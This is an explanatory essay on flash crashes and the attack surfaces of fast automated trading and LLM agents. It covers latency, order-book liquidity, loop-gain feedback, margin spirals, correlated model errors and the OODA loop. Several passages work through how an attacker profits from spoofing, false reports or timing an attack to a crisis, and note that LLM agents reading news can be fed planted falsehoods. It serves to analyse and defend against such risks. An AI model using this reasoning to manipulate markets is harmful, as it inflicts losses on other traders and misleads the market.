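# Flash crashes and attack surfaces in fast automated decision systems

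## What a flash crash is and how a fast automated decision system works

A flash crash is a large, very fast fall (or jump) in price that happens without a comparable change in real value and mostly reverses within minutes or hours. Suppose a share is trading at $50.00 when a sell order reaches the exchange. A few thousandths of a second later, the latest sale is at $45.00. A tenth of a second after that, the share is back at $49.98. The company has announced nothing, and a trader watching the screen would not have had time to react.

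Real flash crashes often last longer and affect far more than one share. On 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by more than 5 per cent in minutes and rebounded as quickly (Liberty Street Economics, *The Flash Crash, Two Years On*, 2012). The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, also points to flash crashes in German and US government bonds, where investors expect stability.

Software now makes most trades. Goehmann (2025), in *AI and the stock market*, gives estimates of 60 to 70 per cent. Financial markets are the best documented example of software that senses, decides and acts faster than people can follow, but military systems and computer networks contain such software too. In any of these settings, a small error or a planted falsehood can cause a large loss before anyone realises that something is wrong.

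### The decision cycle

An automated decision system runs a loop of four steps. It takes in data, such as a message that someone has just sold 200 shares. It interprets the data and may conclude that the price will probably fall soon. It chooses an action, such as selling, buying, canceling an earlier order or doing nothing. Then it acts, and the result appears in the data for the next round. This loop is called the decision cycle, and the delay between an event and the system's response to it is called the latency.

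Software that only forecasts prices interprets data without acting on it. In *Agentic Trading*, a survey of 185 studies, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) distinguish such predictors from agents, which must produce something a market can execute, such as an order or a change of position, and use the outcome in later decisions. An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools.

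How long one round takes depends greatly on who or what is deciding. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The volunteers took 231 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) on average, or 213 once the researchers had subtracted the delays of the monitor and the mouse. That is close to the fastest a human can respond, since the volunteers didn't have to choose between responses. A trader who must judge whether a falling price is real needs far longer.

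Language models vary widely in how quickly they make decisions. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on the same multiple-choice decisions. Commercial LLMs reached over the internet took 1.3 to 6.7 seconds per request, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. Open models running on local hardware without any reasoning took 21 to 105 milliseconds, faster than a person can press a button. The fastest, Llama-3.1-8B, answered in 21 milliseconds but got only 53 per cent right, compared with 81 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, which took 2.3 seconds.

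More reasoning means a longer wait. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, measured about 19 seconds per response for GPT-6.1-sol at medium reasoning effort. And an agent seldom gets by with one call to its model. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with robots, gives the arithmetic for a decision that needs N calls:

$$T \approx N\,(t_{\text{model}} + t_{\text{tool}} + t_{\text{net}})$$

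The time each call takes is the sum of the model's time, the software tool's time and the network's time. If the model takes two seconds per call and the tool and network together take half a second, a decision that requires four calls takes ten seconds.

The fastest trading engines could reply to market data about 75,000 times in the time a person needs to press a button. Firms that practise high-frequency trading (HFT), which is automated, relies on very low latency and holds positions briefly, put their machines in the exchange's own data centre. Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) gives timings for Eurex, the group's derivatives exchange. The shortest possible gap between an outgoing market data message and a firm's incoming reply is 2,787 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), all of it taken up by the exchange's own equipment. In the most active products,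 about ten firms reply in under 2,830 nanoseconds, so their own machines add less than 43 nanoseconds.

The fastest trading firms can start sending an order when the first bit of a market data message arrives, before they have received the rest of the message. If the rest is of no interest, they redirect the half-sent order to an address where the network discards it.

Little judgement is possible in 43 nanoseconds. People or slower software have already interpreted the situation, chosen a response and written it down as a rule, and the engine only checks whether the rule applies. LLM agents can also prepare rules for faster software to apply. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested models on 100 small video games that keep running while the model thinks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 9 per cent of them at natural speed and 75 per cent when the researchers paused the game between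 observation and action. When allowed to write code, the model produced scripts that watched the screen and clicked on its behalf, in one game within 200 milliseconds, and its pass rate at natural speed rose to 31 per cent. A slow model can therefore be part of a fast system if it hands the fast part to a program, but then neither a person nor the model reviews each action before it happens.

Latency matters because conditions can change before an action takes effect. Pan and colleagues therefore distinguish a model's response time from its "action age", the time from the observation until the action takes effect. In their version of the game Snake, a model chose a left turn that was safe on the board it had seen. The answer took 824 milliseconds and the snake moves every 667 milliseconds, so the board was out of date by then and the turn led into a fatal square. A trading program faces the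 same problem whenever it acts on a price it read a moment ago.

### How an order moves a price

Exchanges generally keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy (bids) and sell (asks) at stated prices, rather than setting prices themselves. *Latency and liquidity provision in a limit order book* (2015) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use an electronic order book. A trader who is willing to wait for a stated price places a limit order, while one who wants to trade immediately sends a market order, which is filled at the best price in the book, then the next best, and so on until it is complete.

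Many of the standing offers come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference in price. A market maker who bids $50.00 and asks $50.02 makes two cents on each share they buy and resell, provided the price doesn't move in between.

Here are the bids for the share from the opening example, in five lines. The last column leaves out the market makers.

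| Bid price | Shares wanted, all bidders | Shares wanted, without market makers |
|---|---|---|
| $50.00 | 400 | 100 |
| $49.99 | 500 | 100 |
| $49.95 | 600 | 100 |
| $49.00 | 500 | 500 |
| $45.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A market order to sell 1,200 shares arrives while all the traders are present. It sells 400 shares at $50.00, 500 at $49.99 and 300 at $49.95. The price falls five cents, or 0.1%, and the seller receives $59,980.

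Now suppose the market makers cancel their bids just before the order arrives. The same 1,200-share order sells 100 shares at each of the top three prices, 500 at $49.00 and the last 400 at $45.00, so the price falls by 10 per cent. The cancellations have reduced liquidity, which is how much one can buy or sell without moving the price much. The size of the order and people's opinions of the company haven't changed. *Statistical theory of the continuous double auction* shows more generally that a market order moves the price less when the density of limit orders in the book is higher.

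The price recovers when the market makers return with bids near $49.98, but the seller's sale still brought in only $57,494, which is $2,486 less than it would have with the full order book. Whoever bought at $45.00 keeps the difference unless the exchange cancels the trades. A price chart that ends the day where it began can hide much of this.

Market makers have sensible reasons to leave at the moment when others need them. A standing bid is an offer to buy at a set price, and the people keenest to accept it are those who know that the price is about to drop. If a price lurches for no visible reason, cancelling costs a market maker a few cents of missed profit, while staying could cost much more. Market makers also have a reason to cancel at the first sign of trouble, because a later cancellation may take longer to process. Deutsche Börse explains that during very short bursts of activity,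 messages arrive faster than the trading system can process them, so a queue forms and placing or cancelling an order takes longer. In typical figures for Eurex, the entry point can take in about 8,000 messages per millisecond, while the part that matches buyers with sellers processes about 300.

### Faults, interactions and attacks

The table shows how a price can collapse, but not why the sell order arrived or why the market makers left. Such a collapse can start in three quite different ways.

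One kind of failure is a fault inside a single system. For example, a programmer enters a quantity in the wrong unit, and the program sells 1,200 shares when its owner meant to sell 12. A good enough test of that system alone could have caught the error.

Trading programs can interact badly even when none of them is faulty. Suppose one program sells whenever the price has dropped by more than five cents in a second, which is a reasonable way to limit losses. A market maker's program cancels all its bids when selling picks up, which is also reasonable. Each passes every test its owner can think of. But when both run in the same market, selling causes the market maker's program to cancel its bids, the next sale moves the price further, and the drop triggers more selling. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that, for AI agents in general, errors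 that are acceptable in isolation can compound in a network of agents, so work on making each agent safe will not necessarily remove the risk.

An attacker intends either the collapse itself or something that causes it. The attacker might place large sell orders and cancel them before they trade, a tactic called spoofing, to give other programs a false signal of heavy supply. How easy an attack is depends on the system's attack surface, which is all the points where an outsider can influence what the system does. Trading systems have a large attack surface by design, because almost anyone with a brokerage account can add an order to the book, and every program that reads the book takes in that order as data. An LLM agent that also reads news, company filings and social media, all inputs that Xia and colleagues describe, gives outsiders more places to plant false information.

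The three can look identical from outside because each may produce the same sales at the same prices. They can also combine, since an attacker may well target an interaction that already exists and only need to trigger it. Distinguishing them matters because they call for different remedies. Testing programs one at a time does little to prevent interactions between them, and a safeguard that would stop an accident may fail against an attacker who has studied it.

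### Three questions, and the evidence for answering them

The most basic question is why one small disturbance sets off a cascade of further action instead of dying out. Understanding the mechanism makes it possible to ask whether someone can trigger a cascade on purpose, and how much money, access or knowledge that would take.

Speed may not help when the model behind the decisions is wrong, either because it is poor or because someone has corrupted or misled it. The case for speed is old, and in military thought it goes back to the American fighter pilot John Boyd. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) hints at its limits, using a simulated market that gave better prices to quicker responders. A language model with 14 billion parameters made money at about 0.7 seconds per decision, while one with 7 billion lost money at 0.6 seconds and lost more after compression cut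 its time to 0.4 seconds. This is weak evidence, because the test used two shares on a single day and compression can make answers worse as well as faster.

No single kind of evidence settles these questions. Theory can show that a cascade is possible and under what conditions, but not how often those conditions hold. Official investigators can obtain records of who sent which order and when, so their reports are the best source on sequence and cause. However, they investigate only events serious enough to warrant it, and they cannot test what would have happened without a particular trader.

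Market-wide data help researchers estimate how often events occur, but the estimates depend heavily on what the data contain. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, point out that ordinary order-book data leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. Those data therefore show who won a race to trade at a price, but not whether anyone else tried. Exchange message data also include these failed attempts. Neither kind of data records what a trader intended, so evidence of deliberate attacks comes mostly from court cases and enforcement.

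Unlike any of these, an experiment can change one input, hold the rest fixed and be repeated. The weakness of experiments is realism. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues counted as tested in a closed loop, only 47 came with a clear account of how or when their orders would execute, which is a central detail for a study of crashes. Incidents in military systems and computer networks can show whether the mechanism depends on anything specific to markets, although the public records are thinner. Tests of safeguards help answer all three questions, because a pause that stops a cascade also provides some evidence about what was driving it.

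## Theory: how feedback and similar models turn a small error into a cascade

When selling triggers more selling, the loop gain mostly determines whether the selling grows or dies out. Loop gain is how much further action one unit of action triggers in the next round.

### Loop gain

In a market, the gain is the product of two quantities. The impact coefficient, λ, is how many cents the price falls for each share sold. The response, b, is how many shares other traders sell for each cent the price falls. If someone sells Q shares, the price falls by λQ cents and the others sell bλQ shares, so each round of selling is g = bλ times the size of the one before. Adding up all the rounds gives

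$$Q + gQ + g^2Q + \dots = \frac{Q}{1-g}, \qquad 0 \le g < 1$$

Suppose a share trades at $50.00, every 100 shares sold lower the price by one cent, and the first sale is 1,000 shares. If the other programs together sell 50 shares for each cent of decline, each cent of decline causes another half cent, so the gain is 0.5. The first sale lowers the price by 10 cents, the programs sell 500 shares, the price falls another 5 cents, and the selling continues with each round half the size of the last. In the end traders have sold 2,000 shares and the price has fallen 20 cents, to $49.80.

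If the programs sell 90 shares for each one-cent fall in price, the gain is 0.9, the total sold is 10,000 shares and the price falls by a dollar. Small changes have a large effect when the gain is close to one, so raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 would double the total to 20,000 shares.

With a gain of 1.1, each round is larger than the last and the sum has no limit. The price would reach zero in the 42nd round. In practice, the fall would stop earlier because sellers run out of shares, bargain hunters arrive or the exchange stops trading, all of which the model leaves out.

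The formula doesn't include time, so making every program faster shortens the rounds but doesn't by itself raise the gain. It does leave people less time to intervene. Those 42 rounds would last 42 minutes at a minute each, but only 42 milliseconds at a millisecond each, which is too short for anyone to react.

The sum follows mathematically if λ and b stay the same from round to round, but that assumption about behaviour is doubtful. When market makers cancel their bids during a fall, λ rises and the gain rises with it. In the last column of this table, the gain starts at 0.5 and a fifth of the bids disappear after every round, while the sellers' rule stays the same.

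| Round | Shares sold, gain 0.5 | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1.1 | Gain 0.5 at first, bids thinning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 900 | 1,100 | 500 |
| 3 | 250 | 810 | 1,210 | 313 |
| 5 | 63 | 656 | 1,464 | 238 |
| 7 | 16 | 531 | 1,772 | 444 |
| 9 | 4 | 430 | 2,144 | 2,020 |

Selling in the last column shrinks until round 5. By then the gain has passed one, though an observer might reasonably think the trouble is over. By round 9 the programs are selling twice as much as the original seller did.

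Fosset, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2019), in *Endogenous Liquidity Crises*, found evidence of such thinning in the order book for Euro Stoxx share index futures from September 2016 to April 2017. After prices had trended strongly up or down over roughly 1,000 seconds, the net flow of new offers into the book tended to be lower for the next 50 seconds, with a correlation of about −0.3. Trends were followed by the same decline in three German government bond futures. The feedback account predicts this correlation, but the correlation doesn't prove that price moves drive market makers away, since news could cause both. Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, had already described a similar loop between volatility and the gap separating the best bid from the best ask.

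Fosset and colleagues then simulated an order book in which traders act at random but cancel more often after large price moves. A very large book never emptied when the feedback was below a critical strength, but a liquidity crisis was certain above it. Real markets have crises only occasionally, so either they sit just below the threshold, or the strength of the feedback varies and sometimes crosses it, or only a rare large shock can set off the loop. None of these explanations requires high-frequency trading. Fosset and colleagues point out that the US stock market had a crash on 28 May 1962, when the market makers were people, that was similar in severity to the one on 6 May 2010.

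### Attempts to measure the gain

Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, estimated the gain in E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts on an index of large US companies. They used a Hawkes process, a model in which every event can trigger others, which is also commonly used to study earthquakes and aftershocks. Their "branching ratio" is the average number of further price changes that one price change directly triggers. It is a loop gain measured in price changes instead of the shares used in the model above.

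Their estimate of the ratio rose from about 0.3 in 1998 to between 0.7 and 0.8 after 2007. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010 it went from 0.72 to 0.95, which would raise the multiplier from 3.6 to 20. Nine days earlier, downgrades of Greek and Portuguese government debt caused a fall about as large, but the ratio barely moved. The method seems to distinguish price moves caused by news from those caused by earlier price moves, at least in these two cases.

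The evidence for the long-term rise is much weaker. Filimonov and Sornette used windows of at most 30 minutes, and as trading sped up, more of the reactions fell inside the window, which could raise the measured ratio even if the true ratio stayed the same. Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, allowed for reactions that take longer than half an hour and found a ratio close to one in every period from 1998 to 2011. They also applied the earlier method to artificial data in which the ratio was always exactly one and only the reaction time shortened from year to year. The method wrongly produced a ratio below one that climbed steadily.

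This is a strong objection to the claim that automation raised the gain, but not to the flash crash result, on which Hardiman and colleagues reserved judgement. The review *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) treats both the choice of estimator and the true behaviour of the ratio as matters of debate, so neither figure should be treated as a measure of how close a market is to a crash.

### Liquidity spirals

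Traders who would like to buy during a fall may be unable to pay. Professional traders usually borrow part of the price of what they buy and cover the rest, called the margin, from their own capital. If a trader with $1 million of capital holds $10 million of shares at a 10 per cent margin, a 5 per cent fall in the share price costs the trader $500,000. The remaining $500,000 supports only $5 million of shares, so the trader must sell $4.5 million of the $9.5 million still held. The sale lowers the price and causes further losses, a cycle called a loss spiral.

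A margin spiral starts if the fall also alarms the lender into raising the margin requirement. At 15 per cent, the same trader can keep only $3.33 million of shares and must sell $6.17 million.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen, in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, prove that in their model of such traders, when customers are selling and capital is short, each dollar of lost capital lowers the price by 1/(k − l). Here k depends on the current margin, and l is the feedback from rising margins and from losses on shares the traders already hold. When l is smaller than k, this expands into the same kind of sum as before:

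$$\frac{1}{k-l} = \frac{1}{k} + \frac{l}{k^2} + \frac{l^2}{k^3} + \dots = \frac{1}{k}\cdot\frac{1}{1-l/k}$$

Each term is one trip around the loop, and l/k is the loop gain. The formula also shows why two spirals together are worse than the sum of their separate effects. A spiral with a gain of 0.4 adds 0.67 times the original fall, so two of them acting separately would add 1.33 times. Together they have a gain of 0.8 and add four times the original fall.

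The price can also jump without passing through the values in between. In one of Brunnermeier and Pedersen's examples, an asset is worth 120 and the traders have 900 in capital. The market can settle at 120 or at about 94. If the traders lose 150, they can no longer afford to hold the price at 120, and only the low price remains possible.

These are theorems about the model, and they depend on what lenders know. Margins destabilise prices in the model when lenders set them from recent price moves and can't tell a shortage of buyers from a fall in real value. If lenders knew the true value, they would expect a price below it to recover, and that expected profit would reduce their risk of loss. They would then lower margins as the price fell, which would dampen the spiral. Events in October 1987 fit the first case better. Margins on a US share index futures contract rose from $5,000 to $15,000,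 and by the close on 19 October, thirteen of the New York Stock Exchange's market-making units had no buying power left.

Lenders usually take hours or days to change margins, which is slow compared with a flash crash. But many of the same dynamics could arise within milliseconds if trading firms' own software cuts positions when losses or volatility rise.

### Complexity and tight coupling

These loops can produce a cascade without anyone making a mistake. After studying the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that some systems fail in ways that no single part explains. Such systems are complex, meaning that their parts can interact in ways that the designers didn't foresee and the operators can't quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another with little slack and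 no time to intervene, so trouble in one part spreads to the rest.

Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* attributes the Three Mile Island accident to four failures. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Together they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow calls such an accident "normal" because it is bound to happen eventually in a system built that way, even if it is rare.

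Fast trading has many of the features on Perrow's list, including feedback loops and steps that can't be delayed, and he names global financial markets among the newer risky systems. But he doesn't apply the idea to every financial disaster. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) blames the 2008 financial crisis on fraud and ignored warnings, and says tight coupling only allowed the failures to spread.

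The main objection to Perrow is that he is too pessimistic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that complexity and tight coupling are dangerous, but argue that he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control keeps aircraft well apart and divides the sky into sectors, so controllers have time to correct mistakes.

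One reply is that Perrow also recommends loosening the coupling, and that the hard part is getting anyone to do it. Tight coupling often exists because it is profitable. In a market, a firm that slows down its own programs gives up an advantage to its rivals, while any gain in safety is shared by everyone. So firms may have little reason to prevent an accident even when their engineers know how.

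Hopkins's objection in *The limits of normal accident theory* is harder to answer. He argues that the theory covers very few accidents and that its concepts are ill defined. Perrow accepts the first point, and excludes even Bhopal, Chernobyl and the Challenger space shuttle because people made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. In reply to the second, he cites a study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory, but there is no general measure comparable to a loop gain. Without one, it is too easy to decide after an accident that the system was complex all along, so Perrow's claim is a useful warning about where to look but not a theorem.

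Systems can also be more loosely coupled than they appear. When the year 2000 arrived, many computers mishandled the date, but the failures stayed isolated. *Accidents, Normal* treats this as reassuring evidence about how the world's systems are connected.

### Why similar programs don't cancel one another's errors

It might seem that a market with more traders must be safer, because one trader's mistaken sale will meet another's mistaken purchase. This works only if the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose N programs each estimate the value of a share. Each program's error has variance σ² (the average squared error, if the errors average zero), and any two programs' errors have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Then the variance of their average error is

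$$\frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\sigma^2$$

The first term shrinks as N grows, but adding programs can't reduce the second, because it doesn't contain N. If a single program is typically wrong by 10 cents, σ² is 100 and the typical error of the average, in cents, is as follows.

| Number of programs | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 7.4 |
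| 100 | 1.0 | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

With a correlation ρ of 0.5, going from 100 programs to 1,000 reduces the error of the average by less than a twentieth of a cent. Averaging similar programs, however many there are, is never more accurate than averaging 1/ρ independent ones, which is ten programs when ρ is 0.1 and two when ρ is 0.5.

This theorem holds for people, thermometers and language models alike, but the size of ρ has to be measured. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each response that would push the price towards its true value. The remainder had a variance of 0.021 for a single model, and averaging any number of models could not bring it below 0.010, which is about the variance two independent models would give. More capable models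 were more alike, and sharing a developer made no significant difference.

That figure is rough because the remainder includes sensible reactions to trends as well as errors, and the 21 pairs that the researchers compared came from only seven models. Similarity can also be useful. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that it helped prices track true value when the shared information was accurate but did harm when the information was false.

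In *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides on financial stability, Danielsson (2026) expects most financial institutions to end up using the same few models and data vendors. They would then see the same risk at the same time, and when they all sold, nobody would be left to buy. Programs can make the same mistake without observing one another, so such a sell-off doesn't require herding, in which traders ignore their own information and copy others.

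Hammond and colleagues list feedback loops and correlated failures as separate risks, but each can make the other worse. Suppose 100 programs each mistakenly buy or sell about 100 shares. If the mistakes are independent, the programs' net order is typically 1,000 shares. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 7,100. If the net order is a sale and the gain is 0.9, total sales reach about 71,000 shares, compared with 10,000 when the mistakes are independent. If the programs also share a rule for when to sell, they respond to the price fall together, which can raise the gain.

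### Why a fast loop attracts attackers

An attacker can make the first sale and leave the rest to other traders. In the example with a gain of 0.9, the attacker sells 1,000 shares at an average of 5 cents below $50.00, which costs $50. Other traders then sell 9,000 shares as the price falls from $49.90 to $49.00, at an average of 55 cents below $50.00. They lose $4,950 if the price returns to $50.00. With a gain of 0.5, they would lose only $150.

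More generally, if M is the multiplier 1/(1 − g), the others lose M² − 1 times as much as the attacker spends. The multiplier is squared because when it is higher, more shares are sold and they sell at a worse price. These ratios come from a simple model, and a real attacker can't be sure of the gain in advance. But the money the others lose goes to whoever buys near the bottom, who may well be the attacker.

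Spreading a false report can cost even less than making a small sale. In 1814, Danielsson writes, a man in uniform arrived at an inn in Dover and said that Napoleon was dead, and the London market rallied before the hoax was exposed. A deepfake announcement that a bank is failing could spread worldwide in seconds.

Four conditions make a fast loop worth attacking:

- The system acts on an input that is cheap to supply and that nobody verifies, such as a small order or a headline.
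- Its response is predictable. An attacker who knows that a program sells after a five-cent fall knows how hard to push, and can take a position beforehand.
- There is no time for a check. Finding out whether a bank is really failing takes minutes at best, while a program that reads the headline can sell almost at once.
- Nobody can undo the action. If exchanges reliably cancelled every trade that followed a false report, there would be little profit in spreading one.

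These four conditions come from reasoning about incentives and have not been proved sufficient for an attack to succeed. Predictability, for instance, also helps defenders. Traders who recognise that a price fall is groundless can profit by buying, and their bids reduce the attacker's gain. An attack is therefore most promising when those buyers are slow, frightened or short of capital.

### Attack timing

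A cyberattack can do much more damage when the financial system is already under stress, a combination Danielsson calls a "double coincidence". On a calm day, an attack that stops a bank's payments is costly, but the bank and the authorities can contain it. Danielsson's examples of stressed days are 1 October 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed, and 16 March 2020, during the pandemic rush for cash. On either day, other banks might have taken a missing payment as a sign of insolvency and begun hoarding cash, while the officials who would normally respond were already in emergency meetings.

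The feedback model leads to the same conclusion. If the gain is 0.5 on a calm day and 0.9 in a crisis, the attacker's $50 sale costs other traders 33 times as much in the crisis.

An attacker can find such a day by watching volatility, borrowing costs and the use of central bank lending, which are all visible signs of stress. A hostile state has the time to wait for them. It could also create the stress itself by selling into a thin market, spreading a rumour about a bank or disabling a smaller institution first, and this first stage would look like ordinary market trouble.

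Danielsson's argument rests on assumptions about how banks and officials behave under pressure, and his two dates are hypothetical. If he is right, though, a good record against attacks can mislead the authorities. Each attack the system absorbs on a calm day makes them more confident about attacks of that size, but they learn little about what the same attack would do in a crisis.

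## Theory: does speed still pay when the model is wrong?

John Boyd's case for speed begins with air combat. In his briefings, published by Air University Press as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), Boyd argues that the winner is usually the side that observes, orients, decides and acts faster than its opponent. This OODA loop is the same as the decision cycle, and "orient" is the step of interpreting the data. A pilot who completes a loop sooner changes the situation while the opponent is still responding to the old one. The opponent's picture of the fight is always out of date, so he begins to overreact, underreact or react to the wrong thing. Boyd found the same pattern in the Mongol campaigns and in the German invasion of France in 1940.

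In May 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, imagined competitors who let "Terminators" make decisions while American machines only assisted people. If the Terminators proved "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad," he asked, "how would we respond?" The quotation appears in *Ground Robotics*, a set of slides by Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons.

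In a talk the same month, Work wanted people to stay in control and young officers to learn that the computer isn't always right, according to Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016). But he later told the Center for Public Integrity that no human can keep up with war at machine speed, "so you've got to delegate to machines". Scharre, in a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, compares the pressure to high-frequency trading. Militaries that are uncomfortable with faster decisions may still adopt them because their rivals have.

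Boyd didn't think speed was enough. He called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes what people notice, decide and do. Slightly East of New (2014), a blog about his ideas, describes conflict as a duel of orientations in which each side tries to keep the more accurate model. Boyd also advised distorting the opponent's observations and orientation, and *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* adds that doubt makes an opponent's decisions slower and worse. Unlike a person, a trading program acts on false prices as quickly as on true ones unless someone has written a rule that slows it down.

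Boyd drew on historical cases, which don't show how much accuracy is worth giving up for a given gain in speed. Simple arithmetic can provide a rough estimate.

### The break-even point

Suppose a program makes r decisions a second and is right with probability p. A right decision earns g dollars and a wrong one costs l dollars (g is money here, not loop gain). The expected result per second is

$$r\,[\,pg-(1-p)\,l\,]$$

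Speed multiplies whatever is in the bracket, so it makes a profit or a loss larger but can't turn one into the other. The bracket is positive only when

$$p>\frac{l}{g+l}$$

If a right decision earns $2 and a wrong one costs $3, the program must be right more than 60 per cent of the time to make a profit. At 62 per cent, it earns 10 cents per decision on average. If an attacker or a faulty data feed lowers its accuracy to 58 per cent, it loses 10 cents per decision on average. Over 100 decisions, that is an average of four fewer right ones, which is hard to distinguish from bad luck. The table gives the expected result after ten minutes.

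| Share of decisions right | 1 decision a second | 100 a second | 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | +$120 | +$12,000 | +$1,200,000 |
| 62% | +$60 | +$6,000 | +$600,000 |
| 60% | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 58% | −$60 | −$6,000 | −$600,000 |

If people need ten minutes to notice the problem and stop the program, the bottom row shows the loss from the corruption. A firm that makes its program 100 times faster must detect trouble 100 times sooner to keep its worst-case loss the same. The best-known example of a firm that couldn't do this is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software kept sending orders in 2012 while staff looked for the cause.

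The formula also partly answers Work, though the answer depends on what "bad" means. A careful system that makes one decision a second and is right 99 per cent of the time earns $1.95 a second. A rival that is right only 61 per cent of the time but makes 100 decisions a second earns $5, so it wins despite making worse decisions. At 59 per cent, though, the rival loses $5 a second, and the sensible response may be to stay out of its way. In war, the break-even point may be much higher than 60 per cent. If firing on the wrong target does 99 times as much harm as firing on the right one does good, the system must be right more than 99 per cent of the time. If a single mistake can start a war, the average payoff is of little use in judging the system.

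In practice, speed can raise p because a faster program acts on fresher data. But a program that trades more often also moves the price against itself, which lowers g and raises l, so it needs to be right more often.

### Races for a fixed prize

In some trades, a firm gains nothing by being second. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $50.02 when good news comes out, and bids will soon rise to $50.05. Unless the market maker cancels the offer in time, the first firm to buy the shares makes 3 cents on each, or $30, and a firm that arrives a microsecond later makes nothing.

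Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame such races on the design of exchanges, which process orders one at a time. The prize depends on how far the price moves, not on how fast the winner is. If ten equally fast firms compete for the $30, each can expect $3. A firm that buys a faster connection can expect nearly all of the $30, but once the other nine buy the same connection, each can again expect only $3 and must also pay for the connection.

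Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them together at a single price, so that firms would have to compete on price. In the model in *Discrete or continuous trading?*, however, batching can hurt liquidity except at particularly high or low auction frequencies, and the race for speed can narrow the gap between bids and asks because it makes the fast firms compete harder.

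A race also raises the accuracy that a program needs. When its signal is right, its rivals are after the same shares and it wins only some of the time. When the signal is a false alarm, nobody else wants the shares, so the program gets them every time and loses 2 cents on each when it sells them back at $50.00. If w is the chance of winning a race when the signal is right, the break-even point becomes

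$$p>\frac{l}{wg+l}$$

With ten equally fast firms, w is 0.1 and the program must be right 87 per cent of the time. With no rivals, 40 per cent would be enough. Even if the program's signals are right 95 per cent of the time, out of 1,000 signals it wins 95 of the 950 good trades and all 50 of the bad ones, so about a third of its trades are mistakes.

This is a good reason to buy speed, since a firm that wins every race can make money with a much worse model. However, being first also exposes it to errors that do slower traders little harm. Suppose bad news has lowered the value of the share to $49.95 and a program misreads the news as good. If the program is slow, the market maker has already cut the offer to about $49.96, so the program overpays by a cent. If it is the fastest in the market, it pays $50.02 and loses 7 cents a share. When several firms use the same faulty model, they all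 try to buy at the old price, but only the fastest succeeds and takes the larger loss.

Good forecasts remain valuable even to the fastest traders. *News Trading and Speed* (Foucault, Hombert and Roşu, 2015) models an informed speculator with and without the ability to trade ahead of incoming news. With that ability, the speculator accounts for more of the trading volume and follows short-run price changes more closely, but still earns a large part of the profit from long-term price changes.

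### Making money from false news

Trading on a wrong model usually loses money, but a trader who acts first on a false report can profit if others follow and the trader closes the position before the correction.

In the earlier example with a loop gain of 0.9, one trader sold 1,000 shares at an average of $49.95 and the programs that followed pushed the price down to $49.00. Suppose this trader was the fastest to react to a false report that the company was in trouble, and sold borrowed shares. If buying moves the price as much as selling does, the trader can buy 1,000 shares back at an average of $49.05, return them to the lender and keep $900. Then the company denies the report and the price goes back to $50.00.

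If the denial comes before anyone has followed, the trader must buy the shares back at about $50.05 and loses $100. The bet is therefore profitable on average when the chance that others follow and the trader gets out in time is above 100/(900 + 100), or 10 per cent. This is the break-even formula again, except that p is now the chance that other traders will react. A trader who is almost sure that the report is false may still expect to profit by selling.

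Speed matters a great deal here because whoever sells the last 1,000 shares on the way down receives about $49.05 each, no more than it costs to buy them back. The example overstates the first trader's advantage, since a real trader wouldn't know the loop gain and might be competing with many others to buy back at the same moment. But it shows how a trader can profit from speed without benefiting the market. The first trader makes $900, the programs that followed lose far more if they don't buy back before the price recovers, and for a while the price misleads everyone else about what the company is worth.

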